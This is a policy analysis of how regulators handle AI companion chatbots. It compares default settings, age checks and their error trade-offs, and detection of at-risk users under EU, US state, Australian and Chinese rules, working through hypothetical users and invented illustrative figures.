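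These two worries are connected. If people can turn a feature back on with one tap, those who want it lose very little, and companies lose a lot only if many people leave it off. Those people may not have wanted the feature, in which case the company was profiting from their inertia. Or they might have enjoyed it but never got round to turning it on, in which case they lose out too. Sunstein's suggestion of watching what informed people actively choose could help distinguish between these explanations.

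A better argument for the Commission's choice is that autoplay on a music app has little in common with a companion that pretends to be lonely, and turning both off by default would burden many listeners to protect a few attached users. But that is a reason to treat the features differently rather than leave them all on. The Commission does accept protective defaults elsewhere in the proposal. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that virtual currencies in products that minors use would be off by default for them, and that only a parent could approve turning them on.

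The public consultation is weak evidence either way. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features, while 42% did not choose that option. These figures exclude respondents who opposed EU action, and people who answer Commission consultations are hardly typical of the public.

Consumer and digital rights groups disagree about the result. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, quotes Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation, who called the proposal a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control over their time and money. The digital rights group EDRi had instead asked, in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default.

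Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi compares the off switch to cookie banners. Companies made cookie consent hard to navigate, people got annoyed, and critics used that annoyance to argue against privacy law. She expects confusing controls over addictive features to have the same result.

The comparison is a good warning, but it may apply even more to the rule that EDRi prefers. EU law already requires consent before a website uses non-essential cookies, so those cookies are in effect off by default. Companies show banners because they want people to change that default and can ask on every visit. An off switch in a menu doesn't interrupt users, who are more likely to miss it than be annoyed by it. If simulated affection were off by default, companies that make companion apps would have a strong incentive to keep asking users to turn it on. A protective default would need limits on how often a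 company may ask, and the proposed ban on repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision would provide some.

Other critics think Article 17 already goes too far. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It also argues that a rule about "excessive" use could equally apply to books and television.

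ITIF is right that "addictive" is a stronger word than the evidence supports, but a feature can keep people watching or talking longer than they intended without making them ill. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues found that turning autoplay off reduced daily viewing and session length among 76 Netflix users. Lost time is a modest harm, but it can justify a remedy as small as an off switch. A ban on AI companions would need much better evidence.

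### Defaults on phones and social media

Instagram's Teen Accounts are probably the largest test of protective defaults for young people. Since September 2024, Meta has made teenagers' accounts private and muted their notifications overnight by default. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. In April 2025, Meta reported that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions.

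That figure shows the effect of a default combined with a lock, since these users can't leave on their own. It doesn't count teenagers like Callum who pass as adults, and it doesn't show that the restrictions work. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools and judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputes the report.

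The evidence on screen time also suggests that what happens when a limit is reached matters as much as whether the limit is on by default. TikTok's default prompt after an hour reduced average use by about 1.4%. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave around 2,000 American phone users an app for setting their own daily limits. Those with access to the limits cut their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by about 16% over 12 weeks. The app set no limits by default, yet it reduced use far more than TikTok's prompt did. But its users had volunteered for a study of their phone use, and many of them presumably wanted to cut down, whereas Raymond doesn't yet know that he might want to.

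### Three settings for Raymond

Suppose Raymond's provider turns off its assistant's unprompted messages, simulated affection and memory by default, and he has used it that way since his first pension letter.

Unprompted messages are the easiest feature to justify turning off by default. A user who never asked the assistant to check on him at nine in the evening can't miss a message he has never received. A deadline reminder that he requested should still arrive. The leaked draft of Article 17 draws roughly this line by covering notifications unrelated to the user's own activity.

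Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, found that people who received their notifications in three batches a day felt better, while people who received none felt more anxious. But the people who received none were missing messages from friends and colleagues, whereas nobody is waiting for Raymond's reply when the assistant stays quiet. This setting also protects the other two, because it stops the provider from starting a conversation about them.

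With simulated affection turned off, the assistant would no longer say it missed him, claim to have feelings or express needs of its own. It could still be courteous and gentle about his wife. Removing particular claims is safer than reducing overall warmth, which could increase attachment if the results of Kirk and colleagues hold for this assistant.

Raymond could still ask for affection in conversation. If he asks whether the assistant cares about him, it should answer truthfully and kindly. If he asks it to speak as his wife did, the provider has to decide whether that request alone turns the feature on. A sensible rule would be to send him to the settings page and delay the change until the next day. Some widowers will find this officious, and some will be hurt by it. Agreeing at once would comfort him more that night, but it would let him leave the default while grieving, without taking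 time to think.

Memory is the hardest of the three. A US bill on chatbots for minors lists storing and using personal information from earlier conversations as potentially addictive, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). Interviews also suggest that a shared past with a chatbot makes it harder to leave, though memory did not make the chatbot more engaging in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

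The drawback for Raymond is much clearer. Without memory, he has to explain his pension case again each time, and he may have to tell the assistant every evening that his wife is dead. A provider could let the assistant remember paperwork and forget personal matters, but the two overlap. If he is claiming a widower's pension, his wife's death is the main fact in the file. On the present evidence, the provider should probably leave memory of his paperwork on, keep the assistant from bringing up his wife unless he does, and let him delete what it has stored.

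None of these settings stops Raymond from opening the assistant at eleven and talking until one. To find out whether they help, the provider could give them to a randomly chosen half of its new users. Several months later, it could compare the heaviest users in each half on sleep, time with other people and how hard they find it to cut down. Counting the users who keep the defaults would be easier, but a high share would not show that the settings help, since the overdraft rule also did well on that measure.

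## Age limits and age checks

A default that only a parent can change protects Callum only if the company knows he is 15, and his false birth year hides that. Many new chatbot laws have this problem because legislators have made age their main test of who needs protection.

Age has clear advantages as a legal test. A rule for under-18s protects a child who asks for nothing and never admits to being lonely. Everyone has a single date of birth, so companies and courts know whom the rule covers. This answers Goanta's objection that duties based on personal circumstances are unpredictable. Paternalism is less of a worry with children, and politicians find it easy to agree on age-based rules. California's legislature passed its 2026 law on children and chatbots by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office.

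Age is a crude measure of vulnerability. Most 15-year-olds who chat with a fictional character will probably come to no harm, but some adults will be harmed. Among the adults in the trial by Fang and colleagues, dependence rose slightly with age. A lonely 17-year-old also loses every age-based protection on his next birthday, though he is just as lonely.

### Checking someone's age

For years, most online services checked users' ages only by asking for a date of birth. Research for the British regulator Ofcom in 2022 found that a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an age of 18 or over. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, and newer methods are designed not to rely on what users say their age is.

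In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie so software can compare the faces. The result is accurate if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. But some adults have no documents or refuse to share them, and the photographs are valuable to thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

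Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. A model trained on photographs of people of known ages predicts how old the user is, and the company can then delete the picture. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the American standards agency, the best algorithm was wrong by 3.1 years on average on visa photographs, down from 4.3 years in 2014. An error of three years can classify a 15-year-old as an adult, so companies often set the threshold well above 18, perhaps at 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for a document. This catches more teenagers but also requires many people in their early twenties to show a document.

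Behavioural prediction requires no action from the user. OpenAI began introducing it in ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as how long an account has existed, when the user is active and the age they gave. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its under-18 settings, which restrict romantic and sexual role play, among other things. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access with a selfie. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. That figure doesn't include adults misclassified as minors, an error that can affect far more people.

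### Missed minors and restricted adults

Suppose a companion app has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age predictor identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. One percent of the adults are emotionally dependent on the app. All these figures are invented.

| Users | Restricted as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |
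| Of these adults, 9,000 who are dependent | 450 | 8,550 |

The predictor restricts 135,000 people, and a third of them are adults. It is right about 95% of adults, but the app has nine adults for every minor, so the remaining 5% comes to 45,000 people. If only 2% of users were minors, the same predictor would restrict 49,000 adults and 18,000 minors.

The company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A stricter setting might miss only 2% of the minors (2,000 instead of 10,000) but restrict 15% of the adults (135,000 instead of 45,000). If an adult can correct the mistake with a selfie in a minute, protecting 8,000 more minors may justify requiring 90,000 more selfies. The requirement is a greater burden on adults who confide in a chatbot because they can do so anonymously.

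The predictor covers about 450 of the 9,000 dependent adults, all by mistake. Those 450 can appeal like anyone else, and the most attached probably will. The predictor is less likely to flag Raymond than most adults because he writes to the pension office, which few teenagers do.

Its errors among minors may not be random either. The 10,000 it misses could include many of the most attached, because they have the strongest motive to pass as adults. A boy who chats until well past midnight may also be mistaken for an adult because of his hours.

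### Twelve state laws and what companies must know

Tobey, Carr and Atleson counted 12 American states with laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026 (*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. JCOTS counted 16 states, probably because it included narrower laws such as those on therapy chatbots.

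Ten of the twelve laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, give minors extra protection. These ten generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards that prolong use, and emotional manipulation. Connecticut's stricter law bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot at all if the company can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

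The advocacy group Public Citizen, which promotes its own model bill, rates the state laws less favourably. Its tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists 13 as enacted by 23 June 2026 and classes eight of these as protecting minors from "extreme harms". It lists only Washington's and Georgia's as protecting minors from manipulative features, and Georgia's only from some of them. The distinction matters for Callum because a chatbot could disrupt his sleep for a year without ever saying anything extreme.

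According to Tobey and colleagues, most of the laws protect minors only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This gives companies a motive to avoid learning users' ages. A company would have reason to know that a user who keeps mentioning his homework may be a minor, but a regulator would have to find that evidence in private conversations. Colorado and Georgia try to remove the motive by requiring companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia limits this duty to cases where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

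New York and California have since passed much stronger laws. Both were already among the twelve, so the count of states stays the same.

### New York's restricted version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, as Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not provide to minors. Several are typical of companion chatbots:

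- suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions
- implying a personal relationship with the user
- making emotional appeals or expressing personal opinions
- flattering the user
- raising the user's feelings unprompted
- using personal or health information from a previous session, or from more than twelve hours ago

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. It therefore applies to general assistants as well as AI companions. A company can face a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

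In New York, a company may provide the twelve features only after it has used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't a minor. Until then, every user gets the restricted version, so the company doesn't benefit from not knowing a user's age. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, contrasts this with most companion laws, which protect a minor only if the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is one.

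The state's attorney general can write detailed rules on age checks. If no such rules are in effect, the law sets its own conditions. A company may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult, so Callum's false birth year would not get him treated as an adult. The company must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information after the check unless another law requires the company to keep it.

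The list of features is less carefully drafted. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or unlawful flattery. In another of the forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and comes back the next day to ask about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The memory rule may stop the chatbot from using what the child said about the allergy to give a warning.

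### California's device signal and the GUARD Act

California's SB 1119 turns off memory of past conversations for minors, with an exception for information necessary for the child's safety, which could include a peanut allergy. It is known as Adam's Law, after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2025, and OpenAI and the campaign group Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, which they dropped after criticism from child safety groups. SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026, and its main protections apply from 1 July 2027.

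Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies can either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. To determine age, they rely mainly on a signal from the phone or app store. The person who sets up a device enters the user's age, and each app then receives an age bracket rather than a birth date or a document. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a developer who receives the signal is legally considered to know the user's age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal.

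If Callum's parents entered his real age when they bought his phone, the signal would reveal that he is underage, even though they know nothing about the app. It would not reveal this if he set the phone up himself or uses an old tablet of his father's.

The law requires companies to turn off push notifications and memory for users identified as children, though the memory rule is looser from the age of 16. It also limits these users to one hour per session and two hours a day across a company's chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings. Parental controls usually protect a child only if a parent turns them on, but these protections stay on even if no parent has linked an account. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from showing romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support.

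The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Medill (2026) reports that every chatbot would also have to verify its users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill in April 2026, sending it to the full Senate. In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills on children's online safety and chatbots, setting up a clash with a House-passed package that several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

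### The EU KIDS Act and Australia's code

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would bar children under 13 from social media and give those aged 13 to 15 only limited accounts set up through a parent (Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13*, 2026). For chatbots, the proposal relies on design rules instead of a minimum age. In a non-binding vote in November 2025, the European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

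Article 14 of the proposal bans companion and general chatbots that are accessible to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Roeingh sees two difficulties with this wording. Dependence can build up over months of exchanges that each look harmless, so a provider has to predict it before release, when nobody has used the product that long. A model can also seem like a friend simply because its training rewarded warm, agreeable answers, but the article does not expressly mention training. Even so, the wording suits the problem better than a list of forbidden sentences, because a chatbot could avoid every phrase on New York's list and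 still become the only one Callum talks to.

Article 14 would also bar chatbots, by default, from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where this is necessary for safety. In Roeingh's example, a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day, and the exception would let the chatbot take the first conversation into account. But the company would then have to store some of the most sensitive things a child has told it, and decide what is necessary for safety. That would be hard to decide if, for example, a child says every night that nobody likes her.

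Xinhua also reports that companions and chatbots would be off by default for minors. Roeingh describes a narrower rule, under which companies could not automatically activate or prominently display chatbots embedded in social networks, video platforms or games. Under the rule as he describes it, Callum could still open a separate companion app. None of this is law yet, and it needs the support of the Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

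Since March 2026, an Australian code has required providers of companion chatbots to check users' ages before giving access to sexually explicit material or content that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. The code targets what a chatbot shows a child, so a companion that is merely affectionate and always available can comply with it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When the company doesn't know a user's age |
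|---|---|---|
| Most of the twelve state laws | In force or due in 2027 | The user gets the adult version unless the company has reason to know better |
| New York's S9051B | In force from January 2027 | The user gets the restricted version |
| California's SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | The user gets the restricted version |
| GUARD Act | Approved in committee | The company must verify the user's age |
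| KIDS Act | Proposed | The company must introduce age assurance |
| Australia's code | In force | The company must check before showing certain content |

### What companies have done

Replika's history shows that an age limit does little without an age check. Its maker, Luka, said that minors could not use the app, but Italy's data protection authority found in 2023 that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The authority blocked Replika from processing Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for breaches that included the lack of age checks. It also found that the checks Luka had added since the block were still deficient.

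In October 2025, after lawsuits by bereaved families, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat, its main feature, for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. It also introduced its own model for predicting users' ages, with an outside firm to check the ages of those who disputed the result.

This protects minors from the product about as completely as anything can, but it treats them all the same. A 17-year-old who used the characters to practise French lost access to them, just as Callum did. Teenagers who were already attached to a character also lost a relationship at the deadline, which will always happen when a company checks ages late.

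### Getting past the check

When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups from the country had risen by more than 1,400%. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country. Some people also got past face scans by showing the camera a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. These reports don't show how many children got past the checks, since many of the new VPN customers were presumably adults who didn't want to identify themselves to a pornography site.

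State laws are particularly easy to get around. New York's applies only when the user is physically in the state, and a VPN can make Callum's phone appear to be in New Jersey. He could also have an older cousin do the face scan, or switch to a small foreign app that doesn't check ages. Switching could leave him worse off than before if the new app has no safeguards at all.

An age check can be useful even if some minors get past it. Getting round it takes effort, and many teenagers will not bother for a chatbot they only mildly like. But those who do bother may be the ones the law was written to protect. Regulators should therefore judge an age check by both the share of all minors it stops and whether the heaviest users among them keep using the chatbot.

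### Privacy, speech and lost benefits

The think tank ITIF has made the most sustained case against age-based rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that requiring chatbots to check every user's age inconveniences adults and makes companies collect more personal data. She instead proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on once for each device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on.

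The flag would collect far less data than a passport scan, but a parent has to turn it on, which is the usual weakness of parental controls. California's signal keeps most of the privacy benefit, and people are asked for an age whenever they set up a device. New York's requirement to offer a method without ID also answers part of the objection, but a company can comply with every deletion rule and still have a breach before it deletes the data.

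Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, because minors have free speech rights of their own. In 2025 it let Texas require age checks on pornography sites, a category that does not include friendly chatbots. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague wording of New York's law raises First Amendment concerns. That concern is reasonable when it comes to personal opinions. A ban on a chatbot telling a 17-year-old which of two novels it prefers has little to do with emotional dependence and may be hard to defend in court. A ban on the chatbot saying it will be hurt if he logs off is much closer to ordinary rules on manipulative selling.

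Critics also stress the benefits young people would lose. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) describes companions as patient tutors and as a "safe forum" where users can try out sides of themselves they would hide elsewhere. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council of New York State argues that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, would set the age threshold at 13 rather than 18 to preserve teenagers' access to information.

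Some teenagers, such as a gay teenager who cannot talk to his family, benefit from having a chatbot as a safe forum. Under New York's law, he could still ask questions and get kind answers, but the chatbot would no longer remember who he is, and that memory may be what made it feel safe. The Business Council's claim misdescribes the law, which bans certain features but still lets minors use chatbots. The claim could still prove right in practice if companies decide, as Character.AI did, that excluding minors is cheaper than building a second version for them. An age limit of 13 would avoid that problem but would leave Callum unprotected.

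Supporters have responded mostly by citing endorsements. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) says more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners support the New York bill. Better evidence will be available soon, because companies will have to build restricted versions for New York by January 2027. Researchers could then compare how teenagers there sleep, study and see friends with teenagers in states without such a law.

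### Callum and Raymond under the new laws

If Callum lived in New York and joined a companion app next year, he would start with a chatbot that doesn't claim to miss him or bring up what he confessed the night before. This wouldn't depend on him noticing a problem or changing a setting, or on his parents finding out. But S9051B sets no time limit, so he could still talk until one in the morning. In California he would have to stop after two hours, though he could start again on another company's app. The age check wouldn't show that he is lonely in either state.

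Raymond would pass any working age check, and most of these laws would then do little about his attachment. But under New York's law, he too gets the restricted version until his provider has checked his age. If the check requires a selfie and he never takes one, he will keep an assistant that doesn't pretend to have feelings, but that also can't remember from one day to the next that his wife has died. If the state accepts behavioural prediction instead, the provider can work out from his letters that he is an adult and lift the restrictions without his noticing. Age checks that are easier for adults therefore remove this accidental protection sooner from those who would never have asked for it.

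California's law would let Raymond's provider skip the age check and give everyone the children's settings, but the provider is unlikely to want a two-hour daily limit on all its adult customers. A narrower option would cost less. To comply in New York, the provider has to build an assistant that makes no emotional appeals to a 15-year-old. It could give Raymond the same protection without asking his age, and leave his pension file as it is.

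## Detecting users at risk who have not come forward

An age check will never single out Raymond, because he is 70. But his conversations contain plenty of evidence that something has changed. He talks about his late wife most evenings, sometimes until one in the morning, and the provider stores what he says. A provider that watched for signs of crisis or dependence could step in without waiting for him to ask, and could leave most other users alone. This is Geoffrey Rose's high-risk strategy. As Rose found in medicine, its weakness is that it's hard to predict who will come to harm.

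### From a conversation to a flag

The clearest signal is a message about suicide or self-harm. Dependence appears more gradually, for example when someone asks the chatbot to settle every decision or returns minutes after saying goodnight. Usage records also show the length and time of each session, but it is hard to tell a dependent user from a night-shift worker by those alone.

A classifier turns these signals into a flag. It is a model that takes a message, usually with some of the surrounding conversation, and scores how likely the message is to be a sign of risk, say 0.83. The company chooses a threshold, and any score above it produces a flag. A lower threshold catches more people in trouble but also flags more people who are fine.

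Nguyen and colleagues used their donated Replika and Character.AI chats to test classifiers for emotional reliance. The classifiers used three open models to detect 14 signs, such as users telling the companion that only it can meet their needs, or letting it decide whether their feelings are justified. Each classifier was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases it catches with the share of its flags that are right. For 12 of the signs, at least one version scored 0.70 or more. Claims of exclusivity were easy to detect (0.96). Treating the AI as a genuine companion was the most widespread sign and the hardest of the 12 to detect (0.70), probably because it resembles ordinary friendly talk.

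The classifiers missed every instance of the other two signs: saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people, and returning compulsively. The chats contained only six instances of these, too few to judge with much confidence whether better models could find them. But they are arguably the signs closest to emotional dependence.

Detection would be harder in real use than in this test. One in five test messages was a real case, a much higher share than in ordinary chats. The models could read up to five turns after the message they were judging, which a live system could do only by waiting. The researchers also left out 41 transcripts of pure role play, because a character's despair may not be the user's own. Callum, the lonely 15-year-old, spends his nights talking to a character, so a classifier meant to protect him would have to handle role play.

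### What providers have measured

Providers publish more about their chatbots' replies than about the at-risk users their classifiers miss. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI produced these scores with its own automated grading. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another about their quality only 71% to 77% of the time.

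In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which dependent users tend to have. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025) describes an analysis of 25 chatbots in which every general assistant had a content policy on self-harm, but only 46.7% of the companion platforms did.

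Detection also helps only if it leads to an effective response. The parents of Adam Raine, the teenage namesake of California's Adam's Law, allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, the system repeatedly detected the danger and kept giving a response that wasn't working.

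### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an app has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.5% are at risk. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the users at risk, and a specificity of 98%, meaning it does not flag 98% of the other users. These figures are invented.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 19,900 | 23,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 975,100 | 976,100 |
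| All users | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

About one in six flagged users is at risk. As with the age predictor, a small error rate produces many false positives, because the app has 199 users who are not at risk for every user who is.

A higher threshold would reduce false flags but miss more people at risk. If it cut sensitivity to 50% and raised specificity to 99.9%, the detector would find 2,500 of the 5,000 people at risk and wrongly flag 995 others, so 72% of flags would be right.

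These figures describe a single check. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes fell at random, about 65% of users who were never at risk would get at least one false flag within a year. In practice the mistakes would cluster, so a novelist writing about a suicide might get dozens of false flags while most users might get none.

Another problem is that an accurate flag for dependence may not indicate harm. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of overreliance in six times as many conversations as visible harm, so even with a perfect detector of those signs, at most one in six flagged conversations would have shown visible harm. Joanne, who calls her chatbot her partner, would probably show several of these signs, but flags that described her messages correctly would still give no reason to interfere.

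### Responses that suit a weak signal

Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. The verdicts in the table are judgements about how this applies to a detector that is right one time in six.

| Response | Effect on someone flagged by mistake | Acceptable at this error rate? |
|---|---|---|
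| Stopping sales offers and pleas to stay | Fewer interruptions | Yes |
| A changed reply | A slightly odd conversation | Yes |
| A crisis line number | Irritation, occasionally distress | Yes, for possible suicide risk |
| A forced pause | Loss of company, perhaps on a bad night | Rarely |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | Only where life may be in danger |
| An alert to a relative or friend | Someone close learns something private, and possibly untrue | Only after human review |
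| A call to the police | An officer at the door | No |

If a user keeps deferring to the companion, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it ask for the user's view before giving its own, or offer several possibilities instead of a single answer. If a user seems to be withdrawing from other people, it could encourage them to look for support elsewhere. It might ask Raymond whether his daughter knows how hard the evenings are. The same question would do little harm to a widower who was coping well.

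Showing a crisis number is a mild intervention, but it can still cause distress. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, one person complains that the prompts appear when they are describing their past rather than asking for help, and that this escalates their distress. One complaint doesn't show how common the reaction is, but it does describe what repeated false flags are like for a user.

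Human review makes more drastic steps possible, such as alerting families. Suppose reviewers in the invented case judge 90% of the flagged users correctly. They would confirm 3,600 of the 4,000 real cases and wrongly confirm 1,990 of the 19,900 false ones, so 64% of the resulting alerts would be right, a big improvement. But nearly 2,000 families would still get a frightening message by mistake, and reviewers would have read the private conversations of 23,900 people.

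OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send an alert, and aims to do so within an hour. The alert gives the general reason but no transcript. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, the alert says the user "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages the contact to check in.

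The design handles false flags well, because the user chose the contact, hears about the alert first and can remove the contact at any time. But the user has to set it up in advance, so it does not reach most people who do not seek protection. Raymond, for example, has never opened the settings. Turning it on for everyone would overwhelm the reviewers. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning, which is about 7,000 an hour, although not all of them would meet the threshold for review.

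None of the providers' figures show whether the people they flag end up safer. The closest evidence comes from medicine. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses health records to identify the 0.1% of its patients at highest predicted risk of suicide, and asks clinicians to contact them. McCarthy and colleagues (2021) found that the programme was associated with more treatment and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but not with fewer deaths. So outreach to people who have not come forward can do some good, at least when it comes from a clinician who can offer an appointment rather than a chatbot that can offer only a phone number.

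### Crisis protocols in American states

All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues analysed require companion chatbot providers to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Several also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law covers users who keep talking about suicide after receiving a helpline number. Providers must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what "additional intervention" the chatbot gives these users. This is a sensible response to the problem alleged in the Raine case, although the additional intervention could be another message.

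The laws will produce little evidence about what works. From July 2027, California will require each provider to report annually how many crisis referrals it made, but these counts won't show whether users called the helpline or recovered.

These protocols are designed for crises, so Raymond could talk until one every morning for years without triggering a protocol. If he wrote that he wanted to be with his wife again, the classifier would have to distinguish grief from suicidal intent. Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compares New York's and California's laws with China's draft rules and argues that this focus on crisis reflects a principle. American law lets users decide what form an artificial relationship takes and intervenes only at extremes such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable within the relationship and actively regulates it.

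### China's duty to notice dependence

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has published a full Japanese translation. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants that don't do this, so whether they would cover Raymond's assistant is debatable.

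Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening situation, such as attempting self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires providers to ask users for such a contact when they register.

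This solves the enrolment problem that limits OpenAI's scheme, but some lonely people have nobody to name. Others are afraid of their guardian, and an alert could put them in more danger.

Article 18 covers dependence. When a provider finds that a user tends towards excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that an AI is generating the content. It must also remind everyone of the time after every two hours of continuous use. (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a duty only towards users who seem dependent, but the translated text has no such condition.)

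A pop-up reminding users that they are talking to an AI suits a detector that is often wrong, because it does little harm to people flagged by mistake. But it probably does little to help those who are at risk, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people usually know already that they are talking to an AI. China therefore asks providers to make a difficult and intrusive judgement about each user, and then act on it with one of the weakest tools available.

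The official draft of December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to have a human take over the conversation when someone explicitly proposed suicide. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned of significant new compliance burdens for companies. The final text does not spell out either requirement, but it extends the emergency contact from minors and older people to users in general. Providers must still be able to warn of excessive dependence, which seems difficult without assessing it in some way.

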